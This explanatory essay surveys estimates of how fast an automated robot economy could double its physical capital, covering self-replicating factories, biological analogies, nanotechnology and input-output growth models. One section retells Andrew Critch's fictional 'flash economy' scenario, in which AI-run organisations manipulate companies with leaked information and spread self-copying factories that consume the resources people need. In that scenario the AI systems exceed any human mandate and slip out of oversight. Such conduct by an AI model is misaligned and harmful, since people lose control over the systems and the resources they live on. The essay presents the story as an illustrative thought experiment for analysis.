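# Physical limits on how fast an automated industrial economy could grow

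## What would it mean for an automated economy to double in weeks?

An automated economy is one in which AI systems and robots do the work that people do now, including making more robots. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree widely about how fast it could grow. Published estimates of its doubling time, meaning the time it takes output or the stock of machines to double, range from days to years, while many economists expect no great acceleration. Much of the disagreement is about physical matters, such as how long a power station takes to build or how much copper a motor needs. To double in three weeks, an economy would have to mine, smelt, ship and assemble as much equipment in those three weeks as it already had, and then twice that amount in the next three.

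### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its own size, as savings do at compound interest. Its doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its continuous growth rate. An economy growing at 3% a year has a rate of 0.03 and doubles in about 23 years. One that doubles every year has a rate of 0.69. It grows by 100% over the year rather than 69% because machines added early in the year produce more machines before the year ends.

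| Doubling time | Growth rate (per year) | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 2.6 years | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |
| 3 weeks | 12 | about 170,000 |

A year holds a little over 17 periods of three weeks, so an economy that doubles every three weeks grows about 170,000-fold in a year. At 3% annual growth, the same increase would take about 400 years. Small differences in doubling time also have large effects. After one year, an economy that doubles every three weeks is about 40 times as large as one that doubles monthly.

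Doubling in weeks would be far faster than the growth economists already call "explosive". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the term for a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so recovering from a crash doesn't count. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the research group Epoch AI gets about the same 30% annual growth from a standard growth model once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. The world economy now takes roughly 15 years to double. At 30% a year it would double every 2.6 years, which is still about 45 times slower than doubling every three weeks.

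Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes accelerating growth, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories, so each doubling can take less time than the one before. In either case, a doubling time doesn't specify how long the pace can last, so the claim that an economy could double once in three weeks is much weaker than the claim that it could do so seventeen times in a row.

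### Three things that could double

People who talk of the economy doubling may mean its measured GDP, the volume of its transactions, or its physical stock of machines and the energy they use. These can change at very different rates.

GDP adds up finished goods and services at market prices. If steelworks made a hundred times as much steel and the price fell to a hundredth, steel would bring in the same money as before. Statisticians correct for price changes, but the correction depends on which year's prices they use as weights, and when prices move that far, the choice of year can determine the measured growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point to American farming, which has become vastly more productive since 1900 and now accounts for less than 1% of GDP. Sectors whose productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of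 spending, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Measured GDP could therefore grow far more slowly than physical industrial output.

The number of transactions is even less closely tied to production. Two trading programs could sell the same warehouse of copper back and forth a thousand times a day without moving any copper. The number of transactions could double in an afternoon, given enough computing power and a reason to trade.

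The physical stock, or physical capital, is the factories, machines, buildings, vehicles and power systems that people use to produce things. Engineers can measure it in tonnes, kilowatts and numbers of machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues for measuring growth by physical output rather than GDP, because runaway growth would drastically change the prices used to calculate GDP, and because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. Binder works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and his estimates are among the most detailed available.

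What follows concerns this physical kind of doubling. Output can grow faster than the stock of machines for a while, since a factory that runs 40 hours a week could also run nights and weekends. But a week has only 168 hours, so longer hours can double output only about twice, after which more output requires more factories. The meaning of a claim about doubling also depends on how much of the stock it covers. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, by Forethought's count. It could double much faster without much change in the total stock of equipment, because robots are a small part of it.

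### The flash economy story

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. The fastest of the economic ones, which he calls a "flash economy", is a well-known fictional example of an economy too fast for people to follow.

On Day 1 the company CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. To raise the currency's value through more transactions, it gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable business relationships, broker them by email and take a cut. Five DAOs are running by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. By Day 90 many of them can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the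 stock market, extremely well. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make them more willing to deal. By Day 150 the DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company.

Construction begins within the first six months. DAOs make deals with mining and building companies for large, well-defended facilities, and with robotics companies for machines that the DAOs' research programs mostly designed between days 90 and 120. During months 6 to 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of major real-estate companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. A team of ten carpenters, helped by robots, builds a house in six hours. About 100,000 carpenters build 10,000 houses a day, which Critch takes to be roughly the world's previous rate of urban construction. By the end of month 12, robots have raised output to 100,000 houses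 a day.

Early in the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. Each factory takes around six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until its resources run out. People eventually understand that the DAOs are not working for human well-being, but too late to stop them, and the factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

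Nearly everything in the first five months of this story needs only software and contracts. Bargaining, leaking news, trading shares and buying the real-estate companies change who knows or owns what without creating new buildings, and existing computers could handle much of this work. The mines, robots and houses have to be physically built. Established manufacturers could fill the first orders from their existing plants, but building houses at ten times the world's previous rate would take roughly ten times the cement, glass and solar panels, which would require new plants. The final phase consists entirely of new plants.

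Critch's numbers imply very different growth rates at different stages. Housebuilding rises tenfold in six months at most, so it doubles every eight weeks or faster. If a factory yields five more each day and keeps running, one factory becomes six, and the total doubles about every nine hours. At that rate, the number of factories would grow 280,000-fold in a week. Doubling in weeks therefore describes the middle of the scenario, and growth at the end is far faster. Robots might assemble ready-made parts in the six hours, but somebody or something must first make the parts and the machines that make them.

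None of this is a forecast. Critch tells the story "without taking a position on exactly how fast" it could happen, and includes slower versions in which automation takes years but the outcome is the same. He argues that competition rewards companies for handing decisions to machines, whichever company goes first. The physical speed still matters for preventing that outcome, because it determines how long people would have to notice and respond while there were still few machines.

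### Why workers limit growth today

In today's economy, adding physical capital raises output by less and less, because people have to run the machines. Suppose a country doubles its equipment and buildings while its workforce stays the same. In a standard textbook formula, with capital earning a third of all income, output rises by about 26%. After a second doubling, the country has four times the capital but only about 1.6 times the output. It also has four times as much capital wearing out, and replacing it takes up a growing share of investment. Eventually replacement takes up all of it, and growth that relies on adding capital stops.

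Rich countries have escaped this mainly by making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that productivity growth at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They do not invest far more because workers are scarce, and a new factory is of little use without people to staff it.

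Full automation would mean that AI and robots could do every task in production, including building and repairing more robots. Economists widely accept that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can produce about twice as much, which they call constant returns to scale. People can't manufacture the extra workers today, but under full automation they could, so each doubling of the machines, including robots, would roughly double the capacity to make more machines.

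Trammell and Korinek illustrate the change with a very simple equation. Let *K* be the stock of machines and *L* the number of human workers, with *B* standing for what each worker produces. If machines can fully replace workers, output is

*Y = AK + BL*,

where *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines vastly outnumber people, the second term hardly matters. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA − d*. Take some round numbers for illustration: *A* = 1, with 80% of output reinvested and 10% of machines wearing out. The growth rate is then 0.7, and the stock doubles in about a year.

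To double every three weeks with the same reinvestment and wear, the economy would need an *A* of about 15. The average machine, together with its share of the mines, power stations and roads behind it, would have to produce its own equivalent every three and a half weeks. The equation doesn't limit how high *A* can go. That depends on engineering, and most of the physical limits on growth are limits on *A*. If better technology kept raising *A*, growth would be faster than exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

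Forethought expects whole sets of factories to copy themselves collectively, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the "robots" would look like cranes, excavators or mechanical arms. But automating every task is a demanding assumption, and Binder describes today's AI agents as clumsy and still far from doing all human work. He argues that a small gap would not stop growth immediately. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, which would give engineers more than four years to automate the remaining task if production doubled every year, or about three months if it doubled every three weeks.

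### Who claims what

Some of the best-known estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different stages of growth. The fastest are for a peak after much technical progress. The economist Robin Hanson gave such an estimate for the world economy in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Forethought thinks the number of robots might take about a year to double at first, but later only days or weeks. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman also expects much better technology than today's.

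Binder's estimate of about a year, from *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), assumes that production methods stay as they are today and owners reinvest everything. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he lets the methods change and gets a shorter time. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the common view that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth, which Binder regards as an implicit bet against full automation. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that models of explosive growth break down if returns to extra capital diminish even slightly.

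| Claimed doubling time | Who holds it | What doubles | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks, at the peak | Forethought; MacAskill and Moorhouse as a possibility | Robots; industrial output | Some small animals already multiply that fast |
| A week to a month | Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | World output | Farming and industry each sped up growth 60 to 250 times |
| A few months | Shulman, to 80,000 Hours | The machine economy | Chips, robots and solar panels could quickly repay what they cost to make |
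| Four to eight months | Binder, in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | Physical output | Producers redesign their methods for cheap robot labour |
| About a year | Binder, in *AI industrial takeoff part 1* | Physical output | US data on what each industry needs from the others |
| About a year, at first | Forethought | Robots | Factories' yearly output compared with the value of their equipment |
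| Decades | Acemoglu and most economists, as Binder sums them up | GDP | AI has effects like those of earlier general-purpose technologies |

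## What do self-copying factories and organisms show about speed?

The shortest estimates of doubling time, days or weeks, come from comparing robots with animals. Engineers' designs for self-copying machines and factories would mostly take longer to double, between five weeks and two years. Part of the gap comes from size, since small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Much of the rest depends on how much of the work others have done before the copying starts.

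### A factory on the Moon

In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which sits in a sea of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one by one, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine simply duplicates the tape, the tape never has to describe itself. This answered sceptics who had objected that the machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof for an abstract version on a grid of squares.

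The proof shows nothing about speed. The imaginary machine uses ready-made parts, but in a real economy making the parts is most of the work.

In 1980, a small team at a NASA summer study in California tried to design a factory that could build copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains the appeal with an example from an earlier NASA working group, which had imagined landing 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon to produce a million tonnes of solar cells. This would take 6,000 years if the factory made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more factories.

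The team's "seed" also weighed 100 tonnes, and its robots would spend the first working year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor, while mining robots dug a circular pit around the edge. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful elements, and other machines would cast and cut parts, then assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

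| Part of the seed factory | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team chose one year as a trial value for the factory's copying time, although the design is often quoted as evidence that such a factory could copy itself that fast. They then estimated how heavy a factory would have to be to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. They considered the idea tentatively feasible because the result was a range, 63 to 146 tonnes, that included 100. The lower total leaves out the three tonnes that they noted in brackets for making electronics. The year is also a working year,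 for which their growth table allows two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night.

How fast the number of factories grows also depends on how they divide up the work, even if their equipment is equally productive. If each one builds its own copy, the number doubles every working year and reaches 512 after ten. If they all work on the next one together, 100 factories can finish it in a hundredth of a year, and it can start helping at once. The number then grows about 2.7-fold each working year, doubling every 0.69 years, and the team's table shows 12,367 factories after ten.

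The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* gives a much faster estimate from the same year. It describes a 37-tonne lunar installation that could copy its main equipment in 90 days. Its planners relied on earlier work showing that a chemical plant on the Moon could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year, so six tonnes of plant could handle 60 tonnes of material in three months. The two estimates differ fourfold even in working time, and neither group had a working factory to check its estimate against.

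### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of a self-copying system's parts and materials that it can make without imports. A factory lacks full closure if it cannot make even one kind of part it contains. Its designers can add a machine to make that part, but the new machine has parts of its own, some of which may need further machines.

According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. Otherwise the list of parts grows forever. At an average of one half, a factory with 1,000 kinds of part would need 500 more, then 250, and so on, for a total of about 2,000. The world economy already meets this condition, since its machines, with people's help, make all its machines. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still meet it.

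Materials raise a similar problem. The lunar factory would have to process about 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to supply all 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, because some of them are so rare on the Moon. A design that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would supply more than 90% of the materials, and nearly all the additional soil would be needed for the remainder.

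All that digging and refining would slow the copying. Suppose the factory makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year and its chemical plant can process 40 times its mass in that time. If each kilogram of product takes 45 kilograms of soil, the plant alone would weigh about 112 tonnes, more than the entire seed. At 14 kilograms of soil, it would weigh 35 tonnes. The NASA team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and ship the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", because the system needs them only in small amounts but cannot make them. Typical examples are computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

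To avoid rare materials, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt imagined in 1995 a desert covered with solar panels and suitcase-sized robots, which they called auxons. The robots would scrape up dirt, heat it to as much as 2,300°C to separate out the ten most common elements, and make more panels and robots. Freitas and Merkle give the doubling time as three to six months. They also note that Lackner and Wendt never listed what the robots, furnaces and chip-making plant would consist of, so nobody can tell whether ten elements would be enough.

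Popular accounts made the auxons sound faster still. Bass wrote in *Robot, Build Thyself* that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. Those twenty doublings would bring it to only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America in ten years would require a doubling time of less than four months.

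Computer chips are the hardest parts for a self-copying factory to stop importing. A chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes lithography machines, dust-free rooms and extremely pure chemicals. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) built a spreadsheet model of a lunar industry that becomes self-sufficient in chips only near the end. It starts with 7.7 tonnes of machines from Earth, which build cruder and heavier machines out of poor local alloys. Better generations follow at two-year intervals, making 90%, then 95%, 99% and finally all of their own electronics. In the fastest case, the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes after launches totalling 41 tonnes, doubling about once a year on average.

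If the lunar industry never makes its own electronics, the mass of its imports grows exponentially as the industry does, and within a few decades even the chips alone become too expensive to launch. A self-copying system on Earth could buy its chips from existing factories, which would be easy while it was small. But each time the system doubled in size, it would need twice as many chips. Once it was buying most of the world's chips, it could grow no faster than chip production unless it could operate with fewer chips for its size.

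The growth rate in the model also depends heavily on the speed of 3D printers. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each could produce half a kilogram of parts an hour, when commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, each generation might take as long as ten years to build the next. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the printers have to make more printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that produces 0.1 kilograms an hour, and has power 70% of the time, needs about six months to print its own mass. (Metzger and colleagues give three months, apparently because they multiplied by 70% instead of dividing.)

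### What people have built

The NASA team planned to work up to the lunar factory in steps. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit boards and sections of arm. Next it would start from motors, gears and chips. After that it would get only metal bars and sheets, so it would also have to build the machines that make the parts. In the last step it would start from rock and soil. The team expected the last two steps to be much harder than the others. NASA never funded the programme.

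Engineers have made little progress toward building self-copying machines. Freitas and Merkle report that a 1998 conference offered $1,000 for a physical machine that could copy itself, and nobody entered. Researchers have since built a LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself from a few ready-made modules. It copies itself unusually fast for its size, mainly because it has so little assembly to do.

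The best-known attempt to go further is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to print its own parts. Hackaday's *Machines That Build Other Machines* (2016) reported that ten years of development had not produced a printer that could truly build itself, and that buying one was usually cheaper than making one. RepRap prints its own plastic parts, but *Are self replicating machines feasible* identifies printable motors and control electronics as the main missing pieces. No one has publicly shown a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

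These failures are weaker evidence against fast growth than they may seem, because hobbyists and small laboratories were trying to fit an industrial economy into one machine. An automated economy whose factories collectively copied themselves would have full closure from the start, but it would have to expand all those factories together, including the slowest.

### Why small machines copy faster

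Smaller machines can make their own mass faster, provided their parts move at the same speed in metres per second. If a lathe and everything it makes are shrunk to one Nth of their length, the cutting tool crosses the workpiece in one Nth of the time. The amount of metal the lathe can shape each second falls by a factor of N², because the cut is narrower and shallower, but the lathe's own mass falls by a factor of N³. It therefore processes N times as much metal per second relative to its own mass, and can make its own mass in one Nth of the time.

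Carl Feynman (2024) used this rule in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* to estimate how fast a small automated machine shop, which he calls an Autofac, could copy itself. The Autofac would be a metal box a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and machine tools controlled by an AI in a distant data centre.

He started from a normal machine shop, which weighs about 6,250 kilograms. From the price of the tools, he estimated that a skilled machinist would need about a year to build another one, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Tools at one-fifth scale would work five times as fast. Robots running around the clock would work four times as many hours, but he expected them to be clumsy and take twice as long on each task. Together, these factors cut the year to about five weeks. With full-size tools, the same method gives six months.

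Feynman lists ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions to the rule that things get faster when they shrink. A small oven has more surface for its volume, so it loses heat faster, and motors have to be larger in proportion to the machines they drive. He treats these as minor problems inside the Autofac, but outside it heat loss is a serious problem. Molten steel cools too quickly in small batches, and he guesses that a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, but it would have to be built at full size and at full-size speeds.

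The five-week figure also excludes most of the supply chain. Each new Autofac is made from steel rods, plates and castings, plus about a kilogram of other parts, including all its electronics. Feynman imagines a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three, so outside factories would have to supply about a billion of these one-kilogram packs in three years. Half of them would have to arrive in the last five weeks, at 14 million a day. His plan therefore needs an electronics industry that either grows as fast as the Autofacs or is enormous from the start.

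Commenters on the proposal raised other objections. One pointed out that manufacturers use plastic casings and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper, so a design limited mostly to steel would be less efficient than the economy it was meant to outgrow. Feynman replied that he had simplified the machine so it could copy itself faster, and that it only needed to be efficient enough for its products to be worth more than its inputs. Another asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman answered that engineers had learned by 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones. A third had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its production. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but still needed people between runs.

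A small factory would also make small products. To solve this, Feynman proposes letting the Autofacs multiply at the smallest practical size, then having them build larger machines, which build larger ones still. The slow, full-size work would then happen once at the end instead of in every doubling. This seems right for products that small machines can assemble in pieces. It helps less with steel mills, large transformers and other equipment that works badly when small, if the Autofacs need that equipment to keep multiplying.

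### Flies, rats and bacteria

Living things also tend to reproduce faster when they are small. Freitas and Merkle plotted reproduction time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals. The line they drew through the points gives a reproduction time of

*t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)* seconds,

where *M* is the mass in kilograms. That is about seven months for one kilogram and ten years for 100 tonnes. To reproduce in three weeks, something on the line would have to weigh about a tenth of a gram.

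Freitas and Merkle note that the artificial systems lie close to the line, and infer that self-copying machines a metre or more across would probably need months or years to copy themselves. The artificial systems add little support for this, and most of the evidence comes from the animals, plants and microbes. For example, the chart plots the lunar factory at the one-year copying time its designers assumed, which is a tenth of the time the line predicts. The factory looks close to the line only because the chart covers a very wide range.

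Forethought uses some of the same creatures to estimate how quickly robots could double their numbers at peak speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought excludes them because they may be too simple to go on to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, take about six weeks. Forethought bases its peak estimate of days or weeks on these two animals, though it describes its analysis as a rough research note.

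Flies and rats, however, depend on food that other organisms have made. Laboratory flies eat sugar, yeast and cornmeal, whose molecules are already close to what their bodies need. A rat's six weeks don't include the months it took to grow the grain. The rat's grain is ready-made, like the Autofac's steel castings, and an economy that had to produce all its own inputs would be slower than the rat or the Autofac. Plants are a better comparison because they make their own food. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in two or three days on sunlight, air and the minerals dissolved in pond water, so fast growth doesn't require ready-made food. But duckweed is mostly water and doesn't have to build anything strong.

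Organisms also don't make metals. They build themselves mainly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, at close to the temperature of their surroundings. Industry gets much of its power and strength from copper, steel and silicon, which it has to refine at over 1,000°C. It also ships ore across oceans and sends electricity over hundreds of kilometres, while a fly takes what it needs from the few metres around it. When that runs out, the fly population stops growing.

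A fly makes only flies, using a single design that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. An economy makes millions of products and often redesigns them, and each redesign requires new tools and leads to new mistakes.

None of these differences shows that fast-copying machines are impossible. Flies and duckweed prove that physics allows complicated objects to copy themselves in days, and an engineer could try to combine their speed with abilities they lack. Organisms may not be the fastest replicators possible, since evolution selects for survival as well as speed. Freitas and Merkle think it likely that very small artificial replicators could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as living ones of the same size, but would need more power. The biological figures are therefore better read as proof that fast copying is possible than as a forecast or a strict limit.

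Forethought has a partial answer to the problem of fixed designs. Its replicators could multiply as simple machines, then stop copying and start building more complex ones, following either built-in programming or instructions from an AI. An embryo does something similar when its cells first divide and then specialise. The first stage could be quick. A one-milligram machine that doubled every three days would become a tonne of machines in 90 days. But those machines would have to contain, or be able to obtain, the copper and steel for the next stage, and a tonne of artificial flies made of carbon compounds could do useful work but would supply little copper.

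### Molecular nanotechnology

If smaller machines copy faster, the fastest should be about as small as machines can get. In Forethought's account of an industrial explosion, nanotechnology is the last stage, after AI-directed human workers and robot factories. Freitas and Merkle describe an early idea from the physicist Richard Feynman for making such small machines. An operator would use a remote-controlled machine shop to build a copy a quarter of its size, use that copy to build another a quarter of its own size, and so on. Ten steps would shrink a metre to a micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre.

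In the 1980s and 1990s the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a more ambitious proposal, in which molecular machines would build products by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. Each machine would have to hold a molecule steady against thermal motion, place it to within less than an atom's width, form only the intended chemical bond, and then let go. It would have to do this millions of times with very few errors, and to copy itself it would also have to make all its own components. Freitas and Merkle suggest that such replicators might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, but only if all these steps work and the replicators have enough energy and a way to get rid of their heat.

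Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that the steps could not work. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled all of them would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space. The fingers would be too fat, because they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky, because many atoms would bond to them and not come off.

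Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. His machines would hold whole molecules and let them react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can build complex things. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many materials that industry needs, including steel and silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water, using mechanical positioning. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together could control their reactions precisely enough.

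Smalley's objections are stronger against a machine that could place any atom anywhere than against one that performs a limited set of reliable reactions, which might be enough for the machine to copy itself. The ribosome supports Drexler's claim that molecular assembly is possible, but not his claim that it can make hard, dry materials. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such manufacturing. Both sides relied on calculations and analogies, but an experiment would have been far more informative.

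Researchers have made some progress since then, but only in narrow areas. Freitas and Merkle record that the company Zyvex won a $25 million US government contract in 2001 to develop tiny assemblers, but no self-copying machine came of it. Scientists can move single atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope. They can also design new proteins by computer, work that won part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. As of late 2026, no one has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone one that can copy itself.

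Without self-copying, the method would be too slow to be useful. A single tip that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of carbon. Useful amounts would require trillions of tips working at once, and Drexler's machines would have to make most of those themselves. Forethought allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before robot factories had multiplied very far, in which case growth could be very fast from the beginning. Whether AI could do so that early would depend on how much of the design it could work out by calculation, and how much would take years of trial and error in laboratories.

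## How fast could today's machines reproduce if labour cost almost nothing?

Several researchers have used company and government records of what factories cost and produce to estimate how quickly today's industry could duplicate itself if it never ran short of workers. Most of their estimates lie between four months and two years. The shorter ones assume better technology or large changes in how factories work.

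### How soon a machine earns back its cost

The simplest method divides the value of a factory's equipment by the value the factory adds in a year, which is the price of its products minus the price of the materials and services it buys. With free labour, a factory with $1 billion of equipment that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. Forethought applies this to American manufacturing as a whole, which had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, and gets about two years. Forethought prints both totals in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio, but they must be trillions, because Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts all the country's private equipment and buildings at about $27 trillion.

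Two years is the time the factories would need to earn back their cost, which is slightly different from the doubling time. If each new machine starts earning immediately, growth compounds and the stock doubles in 0.693 of that time, or about 17 months. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the doubling time rises to about 22 months.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would cost something, though Forethought expects automated plants to make up for the robots' cost by running day and night. AI control might also make factories two to four times as productive, and this guess accounts for most of the drop from two years to a year or less.

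Forethought's other method starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours, and under expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour, so it would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price, however, includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owners expect to spread that cost over many years of production. Suppose they normally spread it over ten years. If the number of factories had to double in one year, the price of the robots made in that year would have to cover the whole factory, and this part of their cost would be ten times as high. Building factories quickly would also cost more. For these reasons Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about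 a year because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the factory comparison. The main text gives about a year for the first doublings, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

Another weakness of the robot calculation is that it uses today's wages. A robot could earn $240,000 a year while workers were scarce, but each additional robot would reduce that scarcity. Once robots were plentiful, their earnings would fall towards the cost of making and running them, and the economy would be short of other things, such as buildings and machine tools.

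### Shulman's case for a few months

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman applies the same kind of reasoning to chips, robots and solar panels. He thinks Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000, can do roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain, though it has less memory. If software let the chip do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running.

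He then allows for the cost of the chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the full cost of these assets from one year's sales, it would need to charge up to two and a half times as much. At that price, an H100 would still earn back its cost in about a month.

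Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks one with good enough software could replace several factory workers. With the better technology he expects as the industry grows, a robot would repay its cost in well under a year. Solar panels are slower, with even the best ones in sunny deserts taking about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. Rapid growth would lengthen this time because the panel factories would have to multiply too. Shulman expects roughly another tenfold improvement in solar technology and thinks the energy supply could then double in about a month.

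The phrase "every few months" comes from 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, which describes it as a possibly conservative estimate for the whole machine economy. Shulman's argument includes large improvements in robots and solar panels, so the estimate does not apply to today's equipment. His figure for chips uses existing hardware, but it assumes that software can do a professional's job and that wages stay at $100 an hour while the number of artificial professionals multiplies.

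Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that large, complicated organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones, and that an economy is very complicated. Shulman replied that much of the delay in nature comes from finding food and learning to be an adult. With unlimited feed, chickens bred for meat grow larger than adult wild chickens within six weeks, and engineers can copy a trained AI without training it again. His point about learning is fair, but the chickens, like the rats, depend on ready-made food.

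### An economy with two industries

Forethought and Shulman both had to correct for the factories that make the robots and chips. Those factories have suppliers, which have suppliers of their own, and all of them must double for the economy to double. Correcting the price of one product at a time therefore always leaves some suppliers out.

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to follow the whole chain at once. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then combine the answers into an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The entries for aluminium, for example, include electricity and ore, and the entries for aircraft include aluminium. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage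 points.

John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. This maximum balanced growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. They have to grow together because an industry that lagged behind would soon leave its customers short of supplies.

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how to find this rate. One makes machines, the other makes the material for them, and both use machines.

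- Each new machine needs 0.4 units of material.
- Making one machine a year ties up 0.5 machines.
- Making one unit of material a year ties up one machine.
- Every year, 10% of all machines wear out.

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. It needs 40 units of material, so the material industry must have 40 machines. The machine industry must have 50, which brings the total to 90. Nine of these wear out during the year, leaving 91 of the new machines to expand the two industries. The growth rate is 91 divided by 90, or 1.01 per year, and the economy doubles in about eight months. The same sum for a single machine is

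growth rate = 1/0.9 − 0.1 = 1.01,

where 0.9 is the number of machines that the whole supply chain ties up for each machine it makes in a year.

Speeding up only one industry has a limited effect on growth. If robots could assemble machines instantly and without equipment, the economy would still need 40 machines in the material industry for every 100 it made each year. The growth rate would rise to 2.4 per year, and the doubling time would fall only to three and a half months.

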